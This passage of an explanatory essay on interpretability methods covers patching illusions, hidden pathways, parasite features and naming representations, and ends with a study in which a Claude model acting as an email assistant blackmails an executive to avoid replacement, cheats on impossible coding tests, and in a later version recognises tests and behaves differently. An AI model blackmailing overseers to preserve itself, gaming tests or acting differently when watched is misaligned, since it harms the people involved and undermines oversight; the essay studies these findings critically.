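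The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

| Where the patch was made | Direction from DAS | Same direction without its ignored part | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

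In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that later computation ignores, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. (Every direction there can affect some later computation, so "ignored" means that the three heads mainly responsible for copying the name don't read it.) Makelov and colleagues conclude that, of the two directions, only the one in the residual stream represents the name's position. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

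### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions exist but regard them as discoveries about how networks distribute information.

They argue that the test for an illusion would also reject h3, the one unit that plainly carries the input. The output depends only on 2 × h2 + h3, so the direction of h3, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching along the second part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

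That result depends on leaving the effective part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if the effective part is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and h3 keeps its full effect. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller.) Rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network, though, because the diagonal then passes as well. With only one output, the effective part of every direction points the same way. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h3. The test can be more informative in a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

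Wu and colleagues also point out that the small network can be described another way. If the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it replace h1 and h2 as axes, the diagonal contributes x to the output, the other axis contributes −x, and h3 contributes x, so the diagonal carries the input just as h3 does. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network but reply that in a real model such a description would have to mix activations from separate components. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain two copies of a variable that cancel out.

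The two groups also interpret the evidence from GPT-2 differently. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, although the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to a task like this, and that three with such an effect would together reliably change the answer.

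In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used a patch to make the larger GPT-2 XL output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. They fitted each direction they patched to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues fairly object that such a direction may encode no more than "answer Rome", and that a search with so little data will overfit.

The result with random weights doesn't have this problem. It counts against the MLP direction for the same reason that the scores on untrained Pythia models count against powerful maps.

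### Harmless and harmful departures

Patching h3 puts the small network in the state (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, because every input makes h1 and h3 equal. This unnatural state is harmless because the only mismatch is in h1, which the output ignores. Patching the diagonal also creates an unnatural state, (3, 2, 1), but that state is not harmless in the same way, because it makes h2 active.

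*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that exchanging coordinates between natural states can produce unnatural ones, for almost any shape the natural states form. If they fill a disc, for example, combining the horizontal position of a state at the far right with the vertical position of one at the top gives a point outside the disc. The paper also found unnatural states in language models after interventions with DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

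A departure is harmless to most claims if later computation ignores it. It can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a route that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. In the paper's example, a network assigns an input to class A if three units add up to more than 0, and otherwise to class B. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs:

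| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both patches succeed, but the first works through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both as evidence for the same mechanism. A hidden pathway can also leave the answer unchanged in the contexts a researcher tests and change it in others.

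The paper partly remedies this by penalising DAS for moving activations away from natural states that have the intended values. In a language model based on Llama, a small penalty reduced the departures without lowering IIA. But a smaller departure isn't always safer. In the three-unit network, the harmless state (1, 0, 5) is about 2.8 from the nearest natural state, while the harmful state (3, 2, 1) is about 2.4 away.

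### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeeded for the wrong reason, so methods for detecting them are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

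Each planted unit reads the activations along one direction and stays at 0 unless the reading exceeds the highest value any test sentence produces, so the models answer all the test sentences as before. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If this flipped the answer, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen planted four kinds of pathway. One used new units, another drove a single existing neuron, and a third drove 64 existing neurons. All three pushed individual units outside their normal range. The fourth kind spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual. Altogether, they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

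Distance from natural activations did not identify the wrong-mechanism successes. A useful detector should score a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one more than 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. On the pronoun task, two distance measures from earlier work did so only 21% to 46% of the time, and neither exceeded 62% on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small intervention change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

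Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. It forces later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears:

HPC = max(0, M − M_clamped) / M_typical.

Here M is the patched model's preference for its answer over the alternative, M_clamped is the same preference with the neurons held in range, and M_typical is the median preference in natural runs. If M is 4, M_clamped is −1, and M_typical is 4, then HPC is (4 − (−1))/4 = 1.25.

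HPC ranked the pairs correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When the pathway stayed in range, its accuracy was only 39% to 70% in the three larger models. A version that also tests for unnatural combinations reached 73% to 85% in most of these cases, but only 48% on the pronoun task in Qwen.

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the altered models. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which visible planted pathways (those that pushed units out of range) supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. The last column covers unmodified models and gives the highest share of successes with an HPC above 1 among the standard types of intervention.

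| Model | Pronouns, planted | Agreement, planted | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 0.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 0.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 0% |

The figures for planted pathways measure what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, not how often models have one. Liu and Chen made the shortcuts strong enough that a modest overshoot would change the answer.

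DAS succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples even when it was barred from using the genuine direction and the 32 main directions of natural variation, mostly through visible planted pathways. In GPT-2, nearly all unrestricted DAS successes relied on these pathways, and penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted searches, whose remaining successes on this task still relied almost entirely on the planted pathways.

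Restricted searches in unmodified models gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the genuine direction and one main direction of variation, and none of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. In similar searches on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes had an HPC above 1, as did 47 of 155 when Liu and Chen excluded four main directions. They call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may compensate for the clamping.

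The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against the use of pathways that HPC can detect. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to interventions known to succeed through the wrong mechanism, and it caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. HPC also checks only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways through attention heads or other tokens.

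### Features that borrow a working direction

A patch can mislead even without a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* describes a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a patch along a diagonal between this neuron and the direction for grammatical number can make the subject's gender control the verb, so that a patch from "The woman next to the counter" produces "are".

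A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike in the earlier construction, the model may use both directions, but for different purposes. The patched state may resemble one that the model normally reaches from other inputs, so a test for unnatural activity could miss the problem.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

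a_new = a_base + (r · (a_source − a_base)) w.

The paper proves that such a map exists if one direction separates the two kinds of input, another steers the output, and the inputs of each kind are close enough together. Suppose sentences about women have values between 1.9 and 2.1 on the gender direction, and sentences about men have values between −2.1 and −1.9. On the number direction, the verb is plural above 1 and singular below −1, and every sentence starts at −3. If the map changes the value on the number direction by twice the difference in gender, replacing a man with a woman raises it by at least 7.6, to 4.6 or more, so the verb becomes plural. Replacing one man with another changes it by at most 0.4, so the verb stays singular. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

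The proof also requires the network's answers without intervention to match the algorithm's, because patches between inputs of the same kind don't change the answer. The gender example doesn't meet this condition, since a competent model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". Comparing answers without intervention would therefore show that this algorithm is false, but it wouldn't detect a false algorithm that gives the right answers.

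In experiments on Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. In Llama-3.1 8B, the same kind of intervention made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether the model judged its sentiment to be positive or negative. Rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect in the gender and number experiment.

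The carry-the-one variable in addition is a more worrying case, since a researcher might expect to find it. DAS had scored poorly on it in Llama, and the slightly more flexible map did much better. But the same method could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, even though carrying a one does not add, for example, 3 to a sum. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace they had found for the carry, Llama's accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, or Llama may store a carry variable in some other form.

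Another check is to plot the model's answer at each point in the two-dimensional subspace. For a genuine grammatical-number feature, singular and plural sentences already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, natural inputs separate along one diagonal, but the output changes along the other.

### Control without constitution

The diagonal in the three-unit network resembles the imaginary part that Baumgartner and Casini used against causal betweenness. It responds to the input, and setting it changes the output, but changes in the input don't affect the output through it. Their remedy also works here. If a researcher holds h3 at 1, changes the input from 1 to 5 and lets h1 and h2 respond, the units are at (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

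Running the patch in reverse cannot replace this check. If the input is 5 and the researcher holds the diagonal at its value for an input of 1, the units take the values (3, −2, 5) and the output falls to 1. The diagonal then looks necessary as well as sufficient, although this patch also activates h2.

Whether the diagonal causes the output therefore depends on which interventions are allowed, as it did for B1 when h1 and h2 were both 1. Setting the diagonal changes the output if h2 may take any value, but has no effect if h2 must stay at 0, its value on every input.

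If the goal is only to control a model, an intervention can work through pathways the model does not normally use. But claiming that a state makes up a variable the model uses requires evidence that natural differences in the variable affect the output through that state. For example, patching the carry subspace in Llama can change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. This doesn't show that Llama normally answers 91 because of what the subspace contains.

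## From a causal variable to a named concept

Suppose that changing an axis in a network switches the verb between "is" and "are", and that natural differences between sentences affect the verb through that axis. Then the axis is a cause of the verb, and the model uses it. But the explanation "the model wrote 'are' because it represented the subject as plural" also refers to the subject, which is in the text rather than in the network.

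*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends distinguishing the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state, such as a position on the axis, and the content is what that state represents, such as a plural subject. Interventions change vehicles. Philosophers disagree about what gives a vehicle its content, such as what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. The content might depend on the inputs that produce the state, the behaviour it leads to, the training examples, or its relations to other vehicles.

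### Three conditions for representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, doesn't choose between these theories but collects three conditions that many of them share. For a concept C, they are:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about C.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to do its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent C.

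Harding treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and proposes a test for each.

The test for information is a probe that succeeds on new sentences. If h stands for the activations, the information they carry about C is

I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about C beforehand and H(C | h) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the activations. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half of all subjects are plural, H(C) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number. The number axis meets this condition if its reading after "The keys next to the cabinet", and after other phrases the probe has not seen, reveals whether the subject is plural.

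*Use and usability* (2026) points out that if a state in one brain area can't influence any other area, it plays no part in what the organism does, so it may not deserve to be called a representation even if it carries information.

To test whether a model uses its information about C, a researcher removes that information and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe for C less certain, because nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activations. The intervention must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Suppose BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If an intervention on number makes the two equally likely, BERT seems to have been using number. But the intervention could have the same effect by scrambling BERT's information about which noun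 is the subject.

The output must also get worse in the expected way. A change from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to 50% each is evidence that the model was using grammatical number, but a change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" is not, because only the tense has changed.

Schiffman's axis does well on this test, since agreement depended on it and flipping it reversed the verb's number. But on "The key next to the cabinets", the flip also raised the combined probability of "is" and "are" from 0.57 to 0.76, so it did more than swap their probabilities. The model may simply give "are" a higher probability after a plural subject than it gives "is" after a singular one, or the axis may encode something besides grammatical number. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding suggests checking those that appear in rival explanations, keeping interventions small, and comparing them with random interventions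 of the same size.

The model's mistakes are useful for studying misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes "are" after "The key next to the cabinets". If the axis reads plural, and setting it to singular makes the model write "is", then the axis misrepresented the subject. If the axis already reads singular, the mistake arose elsewhere.

This condition also helps to decide what the axis represents. If the axis represents the number of the upcoming verb, it was correct here, because its value was plural and a plural verb followed. It could hardly ever be wrong, since it largely determines the verb. If the axis instead represents the number of the subject, the same state can be a mistake.

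*Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the misrepresentation condition. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. Even if that is right, a model's mistakes are good evidence about what a state represents, because they are cases where one candidate label applies to the input and another doesn't.

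### Several names for one feature

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't show that the label on a variable is right. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA measures only the model's answer after the intervention, not the variables inside the high-level model.

They built a method around this observation. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for which one should follow a patch, instead of writing an algorithm. For example, to find the variable for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the four answer letters in order. The rule is that the patched model should choose the letter in the position that was right in the source question. With the same amount of data and training, the method did about as well on the MIB benchmark as one that uses answers from a full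 high-level model.

It follows that the score can't choose between concepts that always agree. Suppose C and C′ have the same value on every tested input. Replacing C with C′ in the high-level model leaves all its predictions the same, so

IIA(C) = IIA(C′).

Three possible names for the number axis show how this can happen:

| Beginning of the sentence | Subject is grammatically plural | Subject ends in "s" | Subject refers to several objects | Verb |
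|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys next to the cabinet | yes | yes | yes | are |
| The key next to the cabinets | no | no | no | is |
| The children next to the cabinet | yes | no | yes | are |
| The scissors next to the cabinet | yes | yes | no | are |
| The furniture next to the cabinet | no | no | yes | is |

A test that uses only sentences like the first two gives all three names the same score. "Children" counts against the name "ends in s", while "scissors" and "furniture" count against "several objects".

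The subject and verb agree in number in all of these sentences, so a researcher can't use them to tell which one's number the axis represents. A researcher could instead flip the axis after "The keys next to the cabinet" and have the model continue from "fell because". "Fell" is the same for singular and plural subjects, but the pronoun that follows differs. If the flip changes "they" to "it", that favours naming the axis after the subject's number. If the flip changes only verbs, the verb's number is the better name.

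Knowing what produces a feature can also help researchers name it. Geiger and colleagues note that philosophers often tie a state's content to its causes as well as its effects. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a feature that seemed to promote the next item in any ordered list, but their circuit didn't show what produced it because they had kept only parts with a large enough effect on the model's output.

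Mueller searched instead for parts that affect the feature. These included detectors for particular numbers in the earliest layer, followed by detectors for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. The feature helps continue sequences, but Mueller concludes that it responds mainly to numeric ones. "Next number" is therefore a safer name than "next item".

Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem using equivalence classes. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the interactions tried so far can't distinguish. For example, two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, a method can't recover either one separately.

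A name is therefore justified only relative to particular alternatives, and researchers should state which ones they have ruled out. Some alternatives will always remain. For example, no input could show whether a feature that responds to triangles should be named "has three sides" or "has three angles". The choice between those names depends on a theory of content, but it doesn't affect predictions of what the model will do.

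### From general claims to particular ones

A feature that can change a model's outputs may have played no part in a particular output. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer, but a particular smoker's cancer may have had another cause.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from them, but this doesn't establish that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions. This doesn't establish that the researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A finding that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak applies to that run and may not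 carry over to other prompts.

Researchers usually average the results of patching experiments over many prompts. To explain why a model wrote "are" in response to one prompt, they have to measure the axis's value for that prompt, then set it to singular and check whether the output changes. If setting the axis to plural makes the model write "are" for other prompts, that shows only that the axis can have this effect.

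Even the right experiment can miss a cause when the effect is overdetermined, as in the earlier example where either neuron B or neuron C was enough to make D fire. Mueller points out that removing only one such cause changes nothing, so a simple counterfactual test implies that neither was a cause. In the related case of preemption, one cause produces the effect, but another would have produced it if the first had been missing.

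Some language models have backup heads, which are attention heads that do little until researchers disable another head, whose work they then take over. In the Hydra effect, later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

An example with two imaginary units, A1 and A2, shows how to tell the cases apart. The model writes "are" if at least one of them is 1. In the first case, both are 1. In the second, A1 is 1 and keeps A2 at 0, but A2 becomes 1 if A1 is removed.

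| Case | Natural values of A1 and A2 | Remove A1 | Remove A1 and hold A2 at its natural value | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 1 and 1 | are | are | is |
| Backup | 1 and 0 | are | is | is |

Removing A1 alone has no effect in either case. With a backup (preemption), removing A1 while holding A2 at 0 shows that A1 caused "are". With overdetermination, the researcher has to remove both units to see any effect. Mueller writes that removing components one at a time would find A1 in preemption, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete.

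Joshi and colleagues say that a claim to have found the mechanism implies that the output would have been different without it. That is a reasonable standard for calling a component necessary, but it is too strict for calling it a cause. In the backup case, A1 produced the output even though the output would have been the same without it.

It isn't clear how often two simultaneous causes mask each other's effects in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown this in a large model. Components' contributions usually add up, so removing one causes a measurable drop. But researchers often discard effects below a threshold, which leaves small contributions out of the explanation.

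Mueller recommends removing components in combination and activating them where they are normally inactive. Testing on varied inputs also helps. For instance, a detector of geographical terms and a detector of political terms might have almost the same effect on a component that predicts country names, so on a narrow set of questions each would make the other look unnecessary.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the last event in a causal chain depends on the first. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, even if a concept affects an intermediate feature and that feature affects the output, the output may not depend on the concept. Researchers therefore have to test whether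 changing the concept changes the output, as well as testing each link in the chain.

### Desperation and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report a more ambitious attribution, in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, which left one direction, or vector, per emotion.

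Several checks support the names. The "desperate" vector raises the probability of words such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". The vectors also respond to situations where nobody names an emotion. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

In the main experiment, the model acts as an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding or subtracting an emotion vector, scaled to 5% of the average size of the model's activations.

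| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Another experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when steered 10% away from "desperate" and in about 70% when steered 10% towards it. For "calm", the same change in steering lowered the cheating rate from about 65% to about 10%.

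These results are strong evidence of control, because the effects run in both directions and vectors derived from short stories also change behaviour in programming tasks. If the blackmail rates are exact, 72 of every 100 runs steered towards "desperate" ended in blackmail, and at most 22 of those would have done so without steering. Steering therefore made the difference in at least 50 of the 72, though the rates don't show which ones.

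Mediation is the further claim that the threat of replacement normally leads to blackmail by activating the "desperate" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues compared six versions of the scenario, with 50 runs each, and found that the vector was generally more active in versions that led to more blackmail. That fits mediation, but six versions is a small sample, and whatever made a version more threatening could have increased blackmail in other ways.

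Steering away from "desperate" stopped the blackmail, which also fits. But an intervention can stop a behaviour without acting on its cause, and steering towards "calm", "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail too. A more direct test would keep the threatening text and set the vector's activity to its level in a harmless version of the scenario. If the model then blackmailed about as rarely as in the harmless version, the threat would seem to work mainly through this vector. Subtracting a fixed amount is different because it may push the activity below any level that ordinary text produces, and it could also work through a hidden pathway.

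An experiment on preferences gives better evidence that natural activation and steering work in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. They then steered the model on half of the activities and used the other half as a control. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly the vector's natural activation had been associated with the model's preferences.

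The strongest claim is that the model blackmailed because of the concept of desperation. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both lowered the blackmail rate, which counts against the idea that any negative emotion would raise it. Urgency is a more serious alternative explanation, since desperate people in stories are often running out of time and the "desperate" vector promotes the word "urgent". Researchers could make a second vector from stories about calm people with tight deadlines, remove what it shares with the "desperate" vector from the latter, and test whether the remainder still increases blackmail.

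Joshi and colleagues generally regard steering as evidence of a "control handle". Before saying that a model represents a concept, they would want the steering vector to work on other kinds of input, affect little besides that concept, and combine predictably with the model's other computations. The emotion vectors do well on the first criterion. Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, and found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence showed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

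The word "desperate" also need not be read as the strong claim that Claude itself was desperate, because representing desperation is different from being desperate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* distinguishes a content from a system's attitude to it. For example, believing that a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the assistant. They use the term "functional emotions" and say that these don't imply any subjective experience.

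The paper also attributes behaviour to a concept in passing. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail tests on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because, they say, the final version recognises too often that it is being tested and so never blackmails in this scenario. Comparing the two versions can't establish that this recognition is the cause, because further training may also have made the model less willing to blackmail. It would be more informative to suppress the model's recognition of tests in the final version. If blackmail returned, and suppressing unrelated features equally strongly didn't bring it back, that would be good evidence that recognising the test had been preventing it.
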